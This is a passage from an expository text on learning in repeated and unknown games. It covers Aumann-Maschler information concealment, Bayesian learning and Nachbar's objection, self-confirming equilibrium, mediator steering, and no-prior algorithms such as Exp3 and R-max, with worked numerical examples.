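In a single round, player 1 should pick top in game A and bottom in game B, which earns 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does. Over many rounds this is a very poor plan, because player 2 learns from the first move which game they are in and then picks right in game A or left in game B, so player 1 never wins again.

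Player 1 does better by ignoring what they know. If they pick top or bottom with equal probability in every round, whichever game is being played, player 2 learns nothing and player 1 wins one round in four on average. If both players know which round is last, that is the only round in which player 1 loses nothing by using the information. Over a hundred rounds, player 1 wins 99/4 + 1/2 = 25.25 rounds on average by concealing the information until the last round, but 1/2 by using it from the start.

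Reversing the signs makes player 1 lose 1 wherever they used to win 1. Player 1 should then pick bottom in game A and top in game B, where they lose nothing whichever column player 2 picks. Player 2 learns at once which game it is but can't use this knowledge. If player 1 concealed the game, they would lose an average of 1/4 per round.

### How much to reveal

Aumann and Maschler found one formula that covers both examples. Let *p* be player 2's probability for game A. If player 1 conceals everything by playing the same way in both games, the players are in effect playing an average game, whose payoffs are *p* times those of game A plus (1 − *p*) times those of game B. Let u(*p*) be the value of this average game. In the original example, it pays *p* at top left and 1 − *p* at bottom right. Player 1 should pick top with probability 1 − *p*, which earns (1 − *p*) · *p* against left and *p*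 · (1 − *p*) against right. So u(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), or 1/4 at even odds. With the signs reversed, u(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), or −1/4 at even odds.

Player 1 can also let the first move depend on which game is being played, and so change player 2's belief. That belief may rise after one move and fall after another, but its average, weighted by the probability of each move, must equal the original *p*. Player 1 can produce any set of beliefs with this average, then conceal everything else and earn *u* at the resulting belief.

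The most player 1 can secure in this way is cav u(*p*), the *concavification* of u. It is the height at *p* of the lowest curve that never dips below u and never bends upwards. The curve *p*(1 − *p*) already never bends upwards, so moving player 2's belief can only lower player 1's earnings. The curve −*p*(1 − *p*) bends upwards and reaches zero at both ends, so the lowest such curve over it is the flat line at zero. Player 1 earns zero by making player 2 certain.

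Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(*p*) is the long-run value of the game. Player 1 can't earn more because player 2's belief can't keep moving. If the two games are equally likely at the start, a bound in Renault's proof implies that over *T* rounds player 2's probability moves by at most 1/(2√*T*) per round on average, which is 0.05 over a hundred rounds and 0.005 over ten thousand. When the belief hardly moves in a round, player 1 is playing almost the same way in both games, so earns hardly more than u.

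In some games the informed player should reveal part of what they know. Renault gives this example, again with even odds.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game A, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game B, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game B, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 2 knows the game, they pick middle in game A and left in game B, and player 1 gets nothing. If player 1 reveals nothing about the game, player 2 picks right, where player 1's gains and losses cancel out. Player 1 does best by choosing a row once and keeping to it, picking top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. When player 2 sees top, they put the probability of game A at 3/4. Player 1 then earns an average of 3 per round if player 2 picks left, 1 if they pick middle, and 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 if they pick right. Bottom works the same way with the games swapped,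 so player 1 earns an average of at least 1 per round.

### Learning to predict an opponent

In these games both players know the probabilities of the possible games, and the best strategies come from theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer assumed much less in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Each player knows their own payoffs but perhaps not the other's. Each has a private prior over the strategies the other might follow for the whole series of rounds, plays a best response to it, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. The two priors need not agree.

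The theorem requires each player's prior to give positive probability to anything that has positive probability under the real strategies. Game theorists say such a prior has a "grain of truth", though the term strictly means something slightly stronger, that the prior gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under the weaker condition, the players' predictions become as accurate as one likes, and the players eventually behave nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the real repeated game.

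The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this happens. In any single round, defecting gives a higher payoff, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. A player may also choose never to defect first. If player 1 has chosen round 10 and player 2 round 20, player 1 defects in round 10 and both defect in every later round, which is an equilibrium. If neither plans to defect first, each round of cooperation makes them more confident that the other will not defect, and their play approaches the equilibrium in which both cooperate. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, because that depends on their priors.

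### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked where a suitable prior could come from. Players who are certain of each other's equilibrium strategies have such a prior, but they start in equilibrium and have nothing to learn. A cautious player would instead spread the prior over a wide range of strategies without favouring the equilibrium ones. Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, if both players do this and play best responses, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

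His example is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match, while player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other is following one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. If the other did follow one of the three, the player would learn to predict them. But Nachbar points out that none of the three is a best response to this belief, because the best response is to watch what the other does and take advantage of it.

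Suppose player 1 opens with heads and player 2 with tails. Player 1 now thinks "always tails" is more likely and switches to tails. Player 2 thinks "always heads" is more likely and stays with tails to differ. From the second round on, both show tails and player 1 wins every time. Player 2 has seen player 1 show heads and then tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so player 2 concludes that player 1 is tossing a coin. Against a fair coin every choice is equally good, so player 2 has no reason to change and loses forever, attributing the losses to bad luck.

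A longer list of strategies does not solve the problem. For any non-random strategy player 1 might use in matching pennies, player 2 has a strategy that beats it in every round. If both players' lists are broad and built on the same principles, player 1's list of what player 2 might do includes that strategy. If player 1 can learn to predict it, player 1 would eventually foresee losing every round and change course, so the original strategy was not a best response. Randomising doesn't help either, because when a random strategy is a best response, so is every non-random strategy it mixes.

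Adding more complicated strategies to the list makes the best response more complicated too, so it is still not on the list. Adding every possible strategy fails for another reason. Whatever method a player uses to forecast the next move, some possible opponent always does what the forecast made less likely, so no prior lets the player learn to predict every opponent. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extends the conflict between learning, breadth of belief and best response to a large class of repeated games. It shows only that caution alone does not guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail or is likely to.

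### Can the conflict be avoided?

One reply is that Nachbar requires players to be able to predict too much. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, calls the strategy that always beats a player's own an "evil twin". In many games, an opponent who played the twin would also hurt themselves. Suppose both players gain when their coins differ and get nothing when they match. The twin of a player who always shows heads also always shows heads, so an opponent playing it would earn nothing. No sensible opponent would do that, so a player needn't be able to predict it. Norman shows that players need only be able to predict play in which both sides choose best responses, and that beliefs can then be broad and still lead to equilibrium in many coordination games. Matching pennies remains a problem because an opponent profits from playing the twin.

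Play in matching pennies is harder to predict when the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2001) replaces the money with treats. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If only A shows heads, A buys B a coke, and if only B does, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

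Suppose for now that the players care only about the current round. If each were sure of the other's next move and right about it, one of them would want to change their own. So if both forecasts are right, at least one player must be about to randomise. But a player who chooses only best responses randomises only when exactly indifferent. Say that after ten rounds B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if B's liking for the four treats makes heads and tails exactly equally good at that probability. If chance drew those likings from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero. B could have reached only a finite number of forecasts by any given round, so the probability that any of them makes B indifferent is also zero. In every round, then, at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

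Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. Their theorem takes a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires randomising over all actions, and makes small random changes to its payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's play and play never comes close to equilibrium, whatever learning rules the players use and however patient they are. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still match the equilibrium, so an observer might not notice the failure. The argument depends on players who respond to even the smallest difference in payoff. Economists have found priors that lead to approximate equilibrium in every finite repeated game if players instead sometimes choose slightly worse actions, with a probability that changes smoothly with the payoffs.

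*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by constructing a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. The class includes every strategy a computer program can carry out. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device themselves. Two players trying to predict each other would ordinarily produce a contradiction, which the oracle avoids by answering some questions at random.

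Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to approximate equilibrium in any known repeated game. When the players know neither the game nor each other's strategies, they still converge if they use posterior sampling. An earlier version, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), covered unknown games, but Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

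No computer can run these strategies exactly. A program can approximate them better and better, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. The players must also all rely on the same oracle, which is close to the prior coordination that Nachbar thought the theory would need. The result covers games that a program can describe, but a program can compute almost none of the payoffs that Foster and Young draw from a continuous range.

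### Wrong beliefs that nobody tests

Even where Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds, players learn to predict only what actually happens, and they can stay wrong about what others would do in situations that never come up. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a weaker kind of equilibrium that allows for such mistakes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does best given their beliefs, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs.

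With two players, observed play usually matches a Nash equilibrium. With three it may not, as in this game adapted from Fudenberg and Levine. Two business partners each earn 1 a year as long as both stay. The first partner decides whether to leave, and if the first stays, the second decides. If either leaves, a judge awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. The judge does not know which partner left and has no stake in the decision.

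Each partner stays if they think the judge would favour them with probability less than 1/3, because leaving is then worth less than 1. If both are this pessimistic, neither leaves, so neither finds out how the judge would rule. But the judge must favour one of them with probability at least 1/2, and that partner would earn at least 1.5 on average by leaving. In a Nash equilibrium the partners would be right about the judge, so one of them would leave. The partnership lasts only because at least one partner is wrong. If a coin of unknown bias replaced the judge, the partners' mistake would be about a rule of the game instead of another player's strategy.

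Patience can break such an equilibrium. Suppose the judge always rules the same way, and the first partner thinks there is a 1/5 chance that the ruling would favour them. They get a new partner every year, so only what they have learned carries over. Leaving once earns them 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 on average that year, which is 0.4 less than staying. But if they win, they can leave every year and earn 3 each time, and if they lose, they go back to staying. As before, γ is the weight of next year's money. Measured as a steady yearly income, staying is worth 1 and leaving to learn the ruling is worth 3 × 1/5 + γ × 4/5, so leaving is better when γ is above 0.5. A more pessimistic partner would need a higher γ.

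| First partner's chance of a favourable ruling | Trying the judge pays if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 0.78 |
| 1/100 | 0.98 |
| 0 | never |

In a companion paper, *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine studied large populations whose members play against randomly chosen opponents and learn from their own matches. If the members live long enough, the population settles close to a self-confirming equilibrium. If they are also patient enough, they try enough alternatives that the population settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

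### Waiting for others to experiment

The partner in this example has to try the judge in person. If people can see how other people's cases turn out, each would rather let somebody else go first. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this problem in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), in a model where players face the same slot machine with an unknown arm and see each other's results.

To see the difficulty, suppose two learners each pull one arm per round for two rounds. Both have the same uniform prior for the unknown arm as before. The known arm's average reward is 0.56, slightly more than the 0.556 above which a lone learner with two pulls would not try the unknown arm. The table gives each learner's average total reward.

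| First round | First learner's total | Second learner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tries the unknown arm | 1.120 | 1.120 |
| Only the first learner tries it | 1.113 | 1.173 |
| Both try it | 1.123 | 1.123 |

If the first learner tries the unknown arm and the second waits, the second earns 0.56 in the first round and then copies whatever worked. The trial lowers the first learner's payoff by 0.007 and raises the second's by 0.053, so it increases their combined payoff. But each learner does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither tries the arm. Both would do better if both tried it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma over information.

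With more than two rounds there is also an opposite effect, which Bolton and Harris call encouragement. If my trial succeeds, the others become more willing to try the arm, and I learn from their results. A learner in a group may therefore keep experimenting when a lone learner would have given up. The two-round case has no such effect because nobody can use the results of the second round. Bolton and Harris found that even with encouragement, the group experiments less than would be best for its members as a whole.

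### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

Someone outside the game can also run experiments. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) considers a mediator who knows a game's structure and the odds of its chance moves but not the players' payoffs. The mediator offers payments for particular choices and watches what the players do.

The method requires players to be decent learners, but they don't have to be in equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that each player has *no regret*, meaning that the gap between their average payoff and that of the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. If payments make one choice clearly better than the rest, such a player soon picks it most of the time.

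Suppose a single player gets 0.7 from left and 0.4 from right. The mediator wants to find the smallest bonus that would make right as good as left. That bonus is 0.3, but at first the mediator knows only that it is between 0 and 1. The mediator offers bonuses of 0.25 and 0.75 for right, for many rounds each. At 0.75 the player picks right almost every time, so the bonus needed is at most 0.75, plus a small allowance for the player's learning errors. At 0.25 left is better by only 0.05, and the player may pick each side about half the time, so the mediator learns little. The two offers are far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear result. Each pair of tests shortens the range by at least a sixth. The number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar show that no method can improve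 on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

With several players, the mediator also pays the others to stick to particular actions. For example, to learn what player 1 wants when player 2 picks left, the mediator pays player 2 enough to pick left nearly every time. In a game with several moves, such as Kuhn poker, the mediator sees only the moves that players make, so it must use payments to steer play to the information set it wants to test. Each test takes longer if the game's chance events rarely lead to that information set.

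Payments can never reveal the payoffs completely. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter gets 1 from stag and 0.7 from hare if the partner chooses stag, and 0 from stag and 0.6 from hare if the partner chooses hare. The mediator can find the two differences, 0.3 and 0.6, but not whether a hunter is better off when the partner chooses stag, because adding half a point to everything a hunter gets when the partner chooses hare would not change the hunter's choices. Yorulmaz and Başar test their method on this game with a mediator who wants to maximise the hunters' average payoff. They have to give the mediator that goal in advance, because nobody could work it out from the hunters' choices.

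The second half of the method uses the answers to guide the players. The mediator privately recommends moves, looking for recommendations that serve its goal and that no player would gain by ignoring. While it is still learning, it makes small payments to keep the players following its recommendations. Apart from constants and logarithms, the mediator's shortfall from the best such plan shrinks as *T*^(−1/4) over *T* rounds and the average payment per round as *T*^(−1/8), so ten thousand times as many rounds cut the shortfall by a factor of ten and the payment by a factor of about three. In the stag hunt, the players followed the recommendations almost from the start, and the mediator then slowly moved both of them to stag. In Kuhn poker, the shortfall, the payments and the disobedience all fell over the first 50,000 rounds of guidance.

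The full procedure runs a separate test for each combination of the players' complete strategies, an information set and an action. Kuhn poker has 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of strategies and 24 pairs of information set and action, so the procedure may need up to 98,304 tests. A larger game would require too many tests to run.

The assumption of no regret also excludes the behaviour that Aumann and Maschler studied. A player who expected the mediator to use the answers later might choose the worse action in the tests to mislead the mediator. A no-regret player does not do this for long, because it would lower their payoff in the test itself. Yorulmaz and Başar also assume that players learn separately in each test, without carrying over habits from one to the next, and they list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

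## Can a player do well in an unknown game without a prior?

The no-regret players in Yorulmaz and Başar's tests don't assign prior probabilities to what the game might be. Game theorists call such players non-Bayesian, and have studied since the 1960s how much a player without a prior can be sure of earning without knowing the game's rules.

The usual standard for doing well is the *safety level*, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals the value of the game, so the first player's safety level in Kuhn poker is −1/18 of a chip per hand. A player who does not know the rules cannot compute a strategy that guarantees this payoff and has to learn to reach it by playing.

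Shimkin and Shwartz (1995), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games. Part I*, compare the player's total payoff with what the player could have guaranteed by knowing the game, and require the difference to be small in every possible game. They explain that preparing for the worst possible game would not be enough, because every action may lose in that game, and a player who cares only about that case has no reason to learn anything.

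### Pseudo-games

Alfredo Baños posed the problem in 1968, using the word *pseudo-game* for a game in which at least one player does not know the rules. In his version, player 1 knows only their own list of actions. After each round, player 1 sees how much they lost, but not what the opponent did or could have done. Player 2 knows the whole game and sees everything player 1 does. The loss from a given pair of actions may be random, as in Kuhn poker, where the cards change from hand to hand.

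Baños proved that player 1 can play so that, with probability one, their long-run average loss is no greater than if they had known the game and played it as well as possible. Player 1 picks a mixture (a probability for each action), keeps to it for a block of rounds, and uses the losses to choose the mixture for the next block. The blocks get longer, which makes the average losses more reliable. With two actions, Baños found that making the *n*th block *n*² rounds long works well.

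Nimrod Megiddo obtained the same kind of guarantee for any repeated game, zero-sum or not, in *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players* (1980). Here too, the player sees only their own payoffs.

These results settled what is possible in the long run, but the methods can take a very long time to get there. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, call both methods "extremely inefficient". Comparing whole mixtures would be slow because even ten actions, with probabilities that are multiples of 10%, give 92,378 mixtures. The opponent may also change behaviour between blocks, so a mixture that did well early on may do badly later.

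### Exp3

The same four researchers published the final version of a much faster method in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). They treat the player's actions as the arms of a slot machine, but an opponent decides what each arm pays in each round. The player sees only the payoff of the chosen action, which is called *bandit feedback*. The player must randomise, because an opponent can beat a predictable player in every round, as in matching pennies.

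The Exp3 algorithm keeps one weight for each of the *K* actions instead of testing mixtures. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and η, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the player experiments.

1. Every action starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the player picks action *i* with probability *pᵢ* = (1 − η) · *wᵢ*/*W* + η/*K*, where *wᵢ* is the action's weight and *W* is the sum of all the weights.
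3. The player sees the payoff *x* of that action, credits the action with *x*/*pᵢ*, and credits every other action with 0.
4. The player multiplies each weight by e^(η · credit/*K*).

Dividing by *pᵢ* makes up for the missing information. If the player picks an action one time in ten and its payoff is 1, the action gets a credit of 10 when picked and 0 otherwise. Its average credit is therefore 1, equal to its payoff.

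With two actions and η = 0.2, for example, both start with a probability of 0.5. If the player picks the first and gets a payoff of 1, that action's credit is 1/0.5 = 2, its weight rises to 1.22 and its probability to 0.54. If the player then picks the second and also gets 1, that action's credit is 1/0.46 = 2.17, which is higher because the player was less likely to pick it. Its weight rises to 1.24 and its probability to just over 0.5.

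The *regret* after *T* rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned in total and what the player earned. Auer and colleagues prove that with a suitable η, Exp3's average regret is at most

2.63 · √(*T K* ln *K*),

whatever the payoffs. The table shows what this means per round with ten actions. The last column comes from a similar bound, √(2*T* ln *K*), for a player who sees after each round what every action would have paid.

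| Rounds | Regret per round, own payoff seen | Regret per round, all payoffs seen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 1.26 | at most 0.21 |
| 10,000 | at most 0.126 | at most 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | at most 0.0126 | at most 0.0021 |

Since no payoff exceeds 1, the first bound is uninformative until about 160 rounds. At 10,000 rounds the best η is about 0.037, so the player picks at random in roughly one round in 27. In the 1995 version of the method, regret grew as *T*^(2/3), so reducing regret per round tenfold took a thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many now. No method can improve on this growth rate, because for any algorithm there are payoffs that make its expected total regret at least √(*KT*)/20 once *T* is at least *K*.

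Low regret also secures the safety level. Suppose some mixture guarantees an average of *v* per round. It would have earned at least *v* per round against the moves the opponent actually made. The mixture's total is a weighted average of the single actions' totals, so at least one single action would also have earned at least *v* per round. The player's average falls short of that action's by no more than the regret per round. The player needs to know only the number of actions and the range of the payoffs. Exp3 also needs the number of rounds to choose η, but a version that restarts with larger and larger guesses of that number doesn't, though its regret bound is about four times as large.

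In Kuhn poker, a first player who knows their own decision points but not the payoffs could treat each of their 27 strategies as an action. Payoffs range from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies Exp3's bound by four. The bound then guarantees an average within a hundredth of a chip of −1/18 after about 98 million hands. It takes this many hands partly because Exp3 treats the 27 strategies as unrelated, although many of them would play a given hand the same way.

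### R-max

A repeated game has the same choices in every round. In a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, the choices depend on a state. The players choose actions at the same time, and their joint choice determines the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated game.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives a method for zero-sum Markov games. The agent recognises which state it is in, and after each step it sees the payoffs and the opponent's action. It does not know in advance what payoffs or next state any pair of actions will produce, but it knows *R*max, the highest possible payoff.

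1. The agent starts with a model in which every pair of actions, in every state, pays *R*max and leads to an imaginary state that pays *R*max for ever.
2. It computes the strategy that guarantees the most in this model over a fixed number of steps, and plays it.
3. When a pair of actions comes up in a state for the first time, the agent replaces the imagined payoff with the real one. It also records which state follows each time.
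4. Once a pair has come up often enough in a state, the agent replaces the imagined move to the ideal state with the frequencies it has observed, and computes a new strategy.

A repeated game has no next state to learn, so one observation of each pair is enough. The following game illustrates the method. The payoffs are the agent's, *R*max is 1, and the agent's safety level is 0.3, which it gets by playing top and bottom equally often.

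| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays top** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays bottom** | 0 | 0.6 |

At first the agent believes every outcome gives it 1. Say it plays top, and the opponent, who knows the game, plays right. The agent gets 0 and now expects bottom to be better. It plays bottom, the opponent plays left, and the agent gets 0 again. From then on it has to mix top and bottom.

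| What the agent has seen | Chance that it plays top | What its model guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any | 1 |
| Top–right | 0 | 1 |
| Also bottom–left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also top–left | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Everything | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the fourth row, the agent still wrongly believes that bottom–right pays 1. The opponent can keep the agent from finding out only by playing left every time, but then the agent earns 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 on average, which is more than its safety level. If the opponent plays right, the agent averages only 0.225 but has a 37.5% chance per round of discovering the last payoff.

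Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, even in games with many states, over any stretch of play the agent either earns nearly its safety level or has a reasonable chance of meeting a pair of actions it does not yet know. If its payoff falls short by an amount α, that chance is at least α/*R*max. If the opponent steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations, the agent stays in familiar ones, where its model is right and it can rely on the payoff it computed. Because there is a limited number of action pairs to learn, the opponent can make the agent earn little only a limited number of times.

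The agent never decides to explore, and it often can't tell whether it is exploring, because that depends on the opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz had doubted that separate exploring and exploiting phases would work against an opponent, because the opponent could block learning during the exploring phase. The agent may also finish without knowing the whole game. If the opponent never lets some pair of actions come up, the agent ends with a different strategy from the one it would choose with full knowledge, but it earns at least as much.

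Shimkin and Shwartz had already found a related effect for a player who has a finite list of possible games but no probabilities for them. If the player acts on whichever game best fits the results so far, the loss may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Biasing the estimate towards games with a higher value makes the loss grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100, so a complete list of possible games can help a great deal even without a prior, though their player also benefits from seeing the opponent's moves.

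The number of steps R-max needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but it can still be very large. The proof requires (4*NTR*<sub>max</sub>/ε)³ observations of each pair of actions in each state, where *N* is the number of states, *T* is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum payoff and ε is the permitted error. With ten states, ten steps, a maximum payoff of 1 and ε = 0.1, each pair must be observed 64 billion times in each state. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought the guarantee unlikely to be useful in practical environments, which tend to have far more states.

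### When the opponent's moves are hidden

R-max fills in a table, so it needs the other side's action to put each payoff in the right column. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1997) uses the term *perfect monitoring* when the player sees what the other side did after each round, and *imperfect monitoring* when the player sees only their own payoff. The player in a pseudo-game has imperfect monitoring. A game may have incomplete information under either kind of monitoring.

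In their example, Bob has just married and decides each evening whether to have tea or coffee ready for his wife. Her mood determines how much she likes each drink. Under perfect monitoring he sees her mood after serving the drink, and under imperfect monitoring he sees only how much she likes the drink. Suppose the rewards are either as follows or the same with tea and coffee swapped.

| | Mood 1 | Mood 2 | Mood 3 |
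|---|---|---|---|
| **Tea** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Coffee** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Bob wants a drink that always earns a good fraction of what the better drink would have earned that evening. In this table that drink is coffee, which never earns less than half, while tea earns only a third in mood 1. If the rows were swapped, it would be tea. When the three moods are equally common, each drink earns 1, 2 and 3 equally often in both tables, so if Bob sees only his own rewards, he can never tell which table is right. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that some strategy meets this standard in every game under perfect monitoring, but none does under imperfect monitoring. If Bob only wants the drink with the best worst case, he can find it under either kind of monitoring, because a drink's worst case depends only on its own rewards.

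Exp3 secures the safety level without seeing the opponent's moves, but it handles games with states badly because it has to treat each fixed plan as an arm. A player with two actions in each of twenty states has more than a million such plans. Kuminov and Tennenholtz's *As Safe As It Gets* (2008) gave the first method that reaches the safety level in polynomial time in such games when the agent sees only the state and its own payoffs.

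The agent struggles because it cannot tell which of its payoffs come from the same opponent move. Suppose its first action has paid 0.8 and 0.2, and its second 0.6 and 0.1. If 0.8 and 0.6 come from the same opponent move, the first action is always better and the safety level is 0.2. If 0.8 and 0.1 do, the agent can guarantee about 0.42 by mixing the two actions.

Kuminov and Tennenholtz's agent learns which payoffs belong to which of the opponent's moves by counting. Now and then it picks an action at random and records the payoff. If the opponent makes one move 70% of the time, the payoffs for that move make up about 70% of the record for each action, so the agent can match them. If the opponent makes both moves equally often, the counts can't separate them, but the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. It treats the two moves as one that pays the average, which is 0.5 for the first action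 and 0.35 for the second, so it plays the first action and earns 0.5 on average. If the opponent later shifts to the move that pays 0.2, the counts become uneven and the agent can match the payoffs to the moves.

The method needs every opponent move to produce a different payoff against any given action. Card games rarely satisfy this. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who loses the ante gets −1 whether the opponent held the queen or the king.

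*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) considers the reverse situation, in which a player sees the opponent's moves but never any payoffs. A company might see a rival's advertisements without knowing what either firm gains from them. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same actions, and swapping their moves swaps their payoffs. Feldman and colleagues had shown in 2010 that a "copycat" strategy nearly breaks even against any opponent in such games, with a total gain or loss that grows at most as *n*√*T* for *n* actions and *T* rounds. A player breaks even if each pair of moves occurs equally often in both orders, and can aim for this balance without knowing the payoffs. Simply repeating the opponent's last move would not work, because in rock-paper-scissors an opponent who noticed could win every round.

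### Actions that cannot be undone

In all these methods the learner can make up for its early mistakes. Suppose instead that one of two doors leads to a room that pays 1 in every step, the other leads to a room that pays nothing, and the player cannot go back after entering. A player who knew the rules would earn 1 per step. A player who picks the left door with probability *q* earns *q* per step on average if the left door is the good one and 1 − *q* if it is not. Without a prior, they can therefore guarantee no more than 1/2, even though they learn which door is good as soon as they enter.

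Optimism can make the player do worse. If the player may also stay outside for a guaranteed 0.9 per step, R-max still goes through a door, because the reward in its model is 1 behind both doors. A Bayesian who thought the doors equally likely to be the good one would stay outside.

Brafman and Tennenholtz deal with such traps by holding the agent to a lower standard, which is what it could guarantee from the worst state in the game (here, the room with no payoff). They regard their result as interesting mainly for games in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Kuminov and Tennenholtz instead assume that the agent always has a "reset" action, which gives no payoff and returns it to the start. They remark that learning would otherwise be impossible, because one untried action could trap the agent permanently in an inferior part of the game. Their agent resets after every *T*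 steps, much as a card player starts a new hand.

### What the guarantee is worth

A player without a prior avoids some of the failures of Bayesian learners. In Nachbar's game of matching pennies, player 2 shows tails every time, always loses, and attributes the losses to bad luck. A player 2 who used Exp3 would sometimes show heads, see it win and show it more often. Over enough rounds, their average payoff could not stay noticeably below what they would get by winning half the rounds, whatever player 1 did. Exp3 does not need to predict the opponent, so Foster and Young's result about unpredictable opponents does not undermine this guarantee.

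In return, the player can't use even reasonable assumptions about the game. A Bayesian can use them to make a sensible choice in the first round, whereas with ten actions Exp3 guarantees nothing for the first 160 rounds.

The safety level can also be a low target. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker never bets after a check and calls a bet only with the king. The first player's simplest equilibrium strategy, which always checks, averages zero against this opponent. That is better than the safety level of −1/18, but betting with the jack and the king and checking with the queen would average 1/6 of a chip. R-max guarantees only the safety level, while Exp3 has a stronger guarantee because its performance is measured against the best fixed choice given the opponent's actual moves, which here earns at least 1/6. A player is *Hannan-consistent* if their regret per round goes to zero with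 probability one, and Auer and colleagues give a variant of Exp3 with this property.

Even low regret is a weak standard when the opponent reacts to the player's moves. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 1. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round. But regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves would have stayed the same whatever the player did, and against any fixed move, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating. A player with low regret must therefore defect in nearly every round, which earns only about 2 per round, the safety level. A Bayesian whose prior included copying opponents could learn that cooperating earns more.

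Two players who both play safe need not be in equilibrium either. Suppose the two friends are choosing between Bach and Stravinsky, with no Mozart concert. As before, the first friend gets 3 and the second gets 1 if they meet at Bach, the reverse if they meet at Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they miss each other. The first friend can guarantee an average of 0.75 by going to Bach one time in four, and the second can do the same by going to Stravinsky one time in four. If both do this, each averages 0.75, but either could raise their average to 2.25 by always going to the concert they prefer while the other's strategy stays the same.

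## How many plays does it take to learn an equilibrium of an unknown game?

Exp3 treats each complete strategy as a separate arm. A player with two actions at each of a hundred information sets may have 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, far too many to try. But in poker, a hand in which the player calls with a queen is evidence about every strategy that calls with a queen, and a learner that applies it to all of them needs far fewer hands.

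### Learning both sides of a game

Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, studied zero-sum games in which the payoffs, the probabilities of chance events and the game tree are all unknown. Players receive *bandit feedback*, meaning that after each play of the game they know only their own information sets, moves and payoffs. The learner finds out which moves are available at an information set when it first reaches it. Beyond that, it needs only rough upper limits on the number of actions and the length of the game, which it uses to set how fast it adjusts its strategy. The players are assumed to have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done.

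This learner has more information than the person at the screen with two buttons because it sees its own card and the betting. It can therefore tell its information sets apart, but it doesn't know in advance how many there are.

One program controls both players, who learn by playing each other, and it must then output a strategy for each. The strategies are judged by their *exploitability gap*, the sum of their exploitabilities, which is zero only at an equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the goal is a gap of at most ε.

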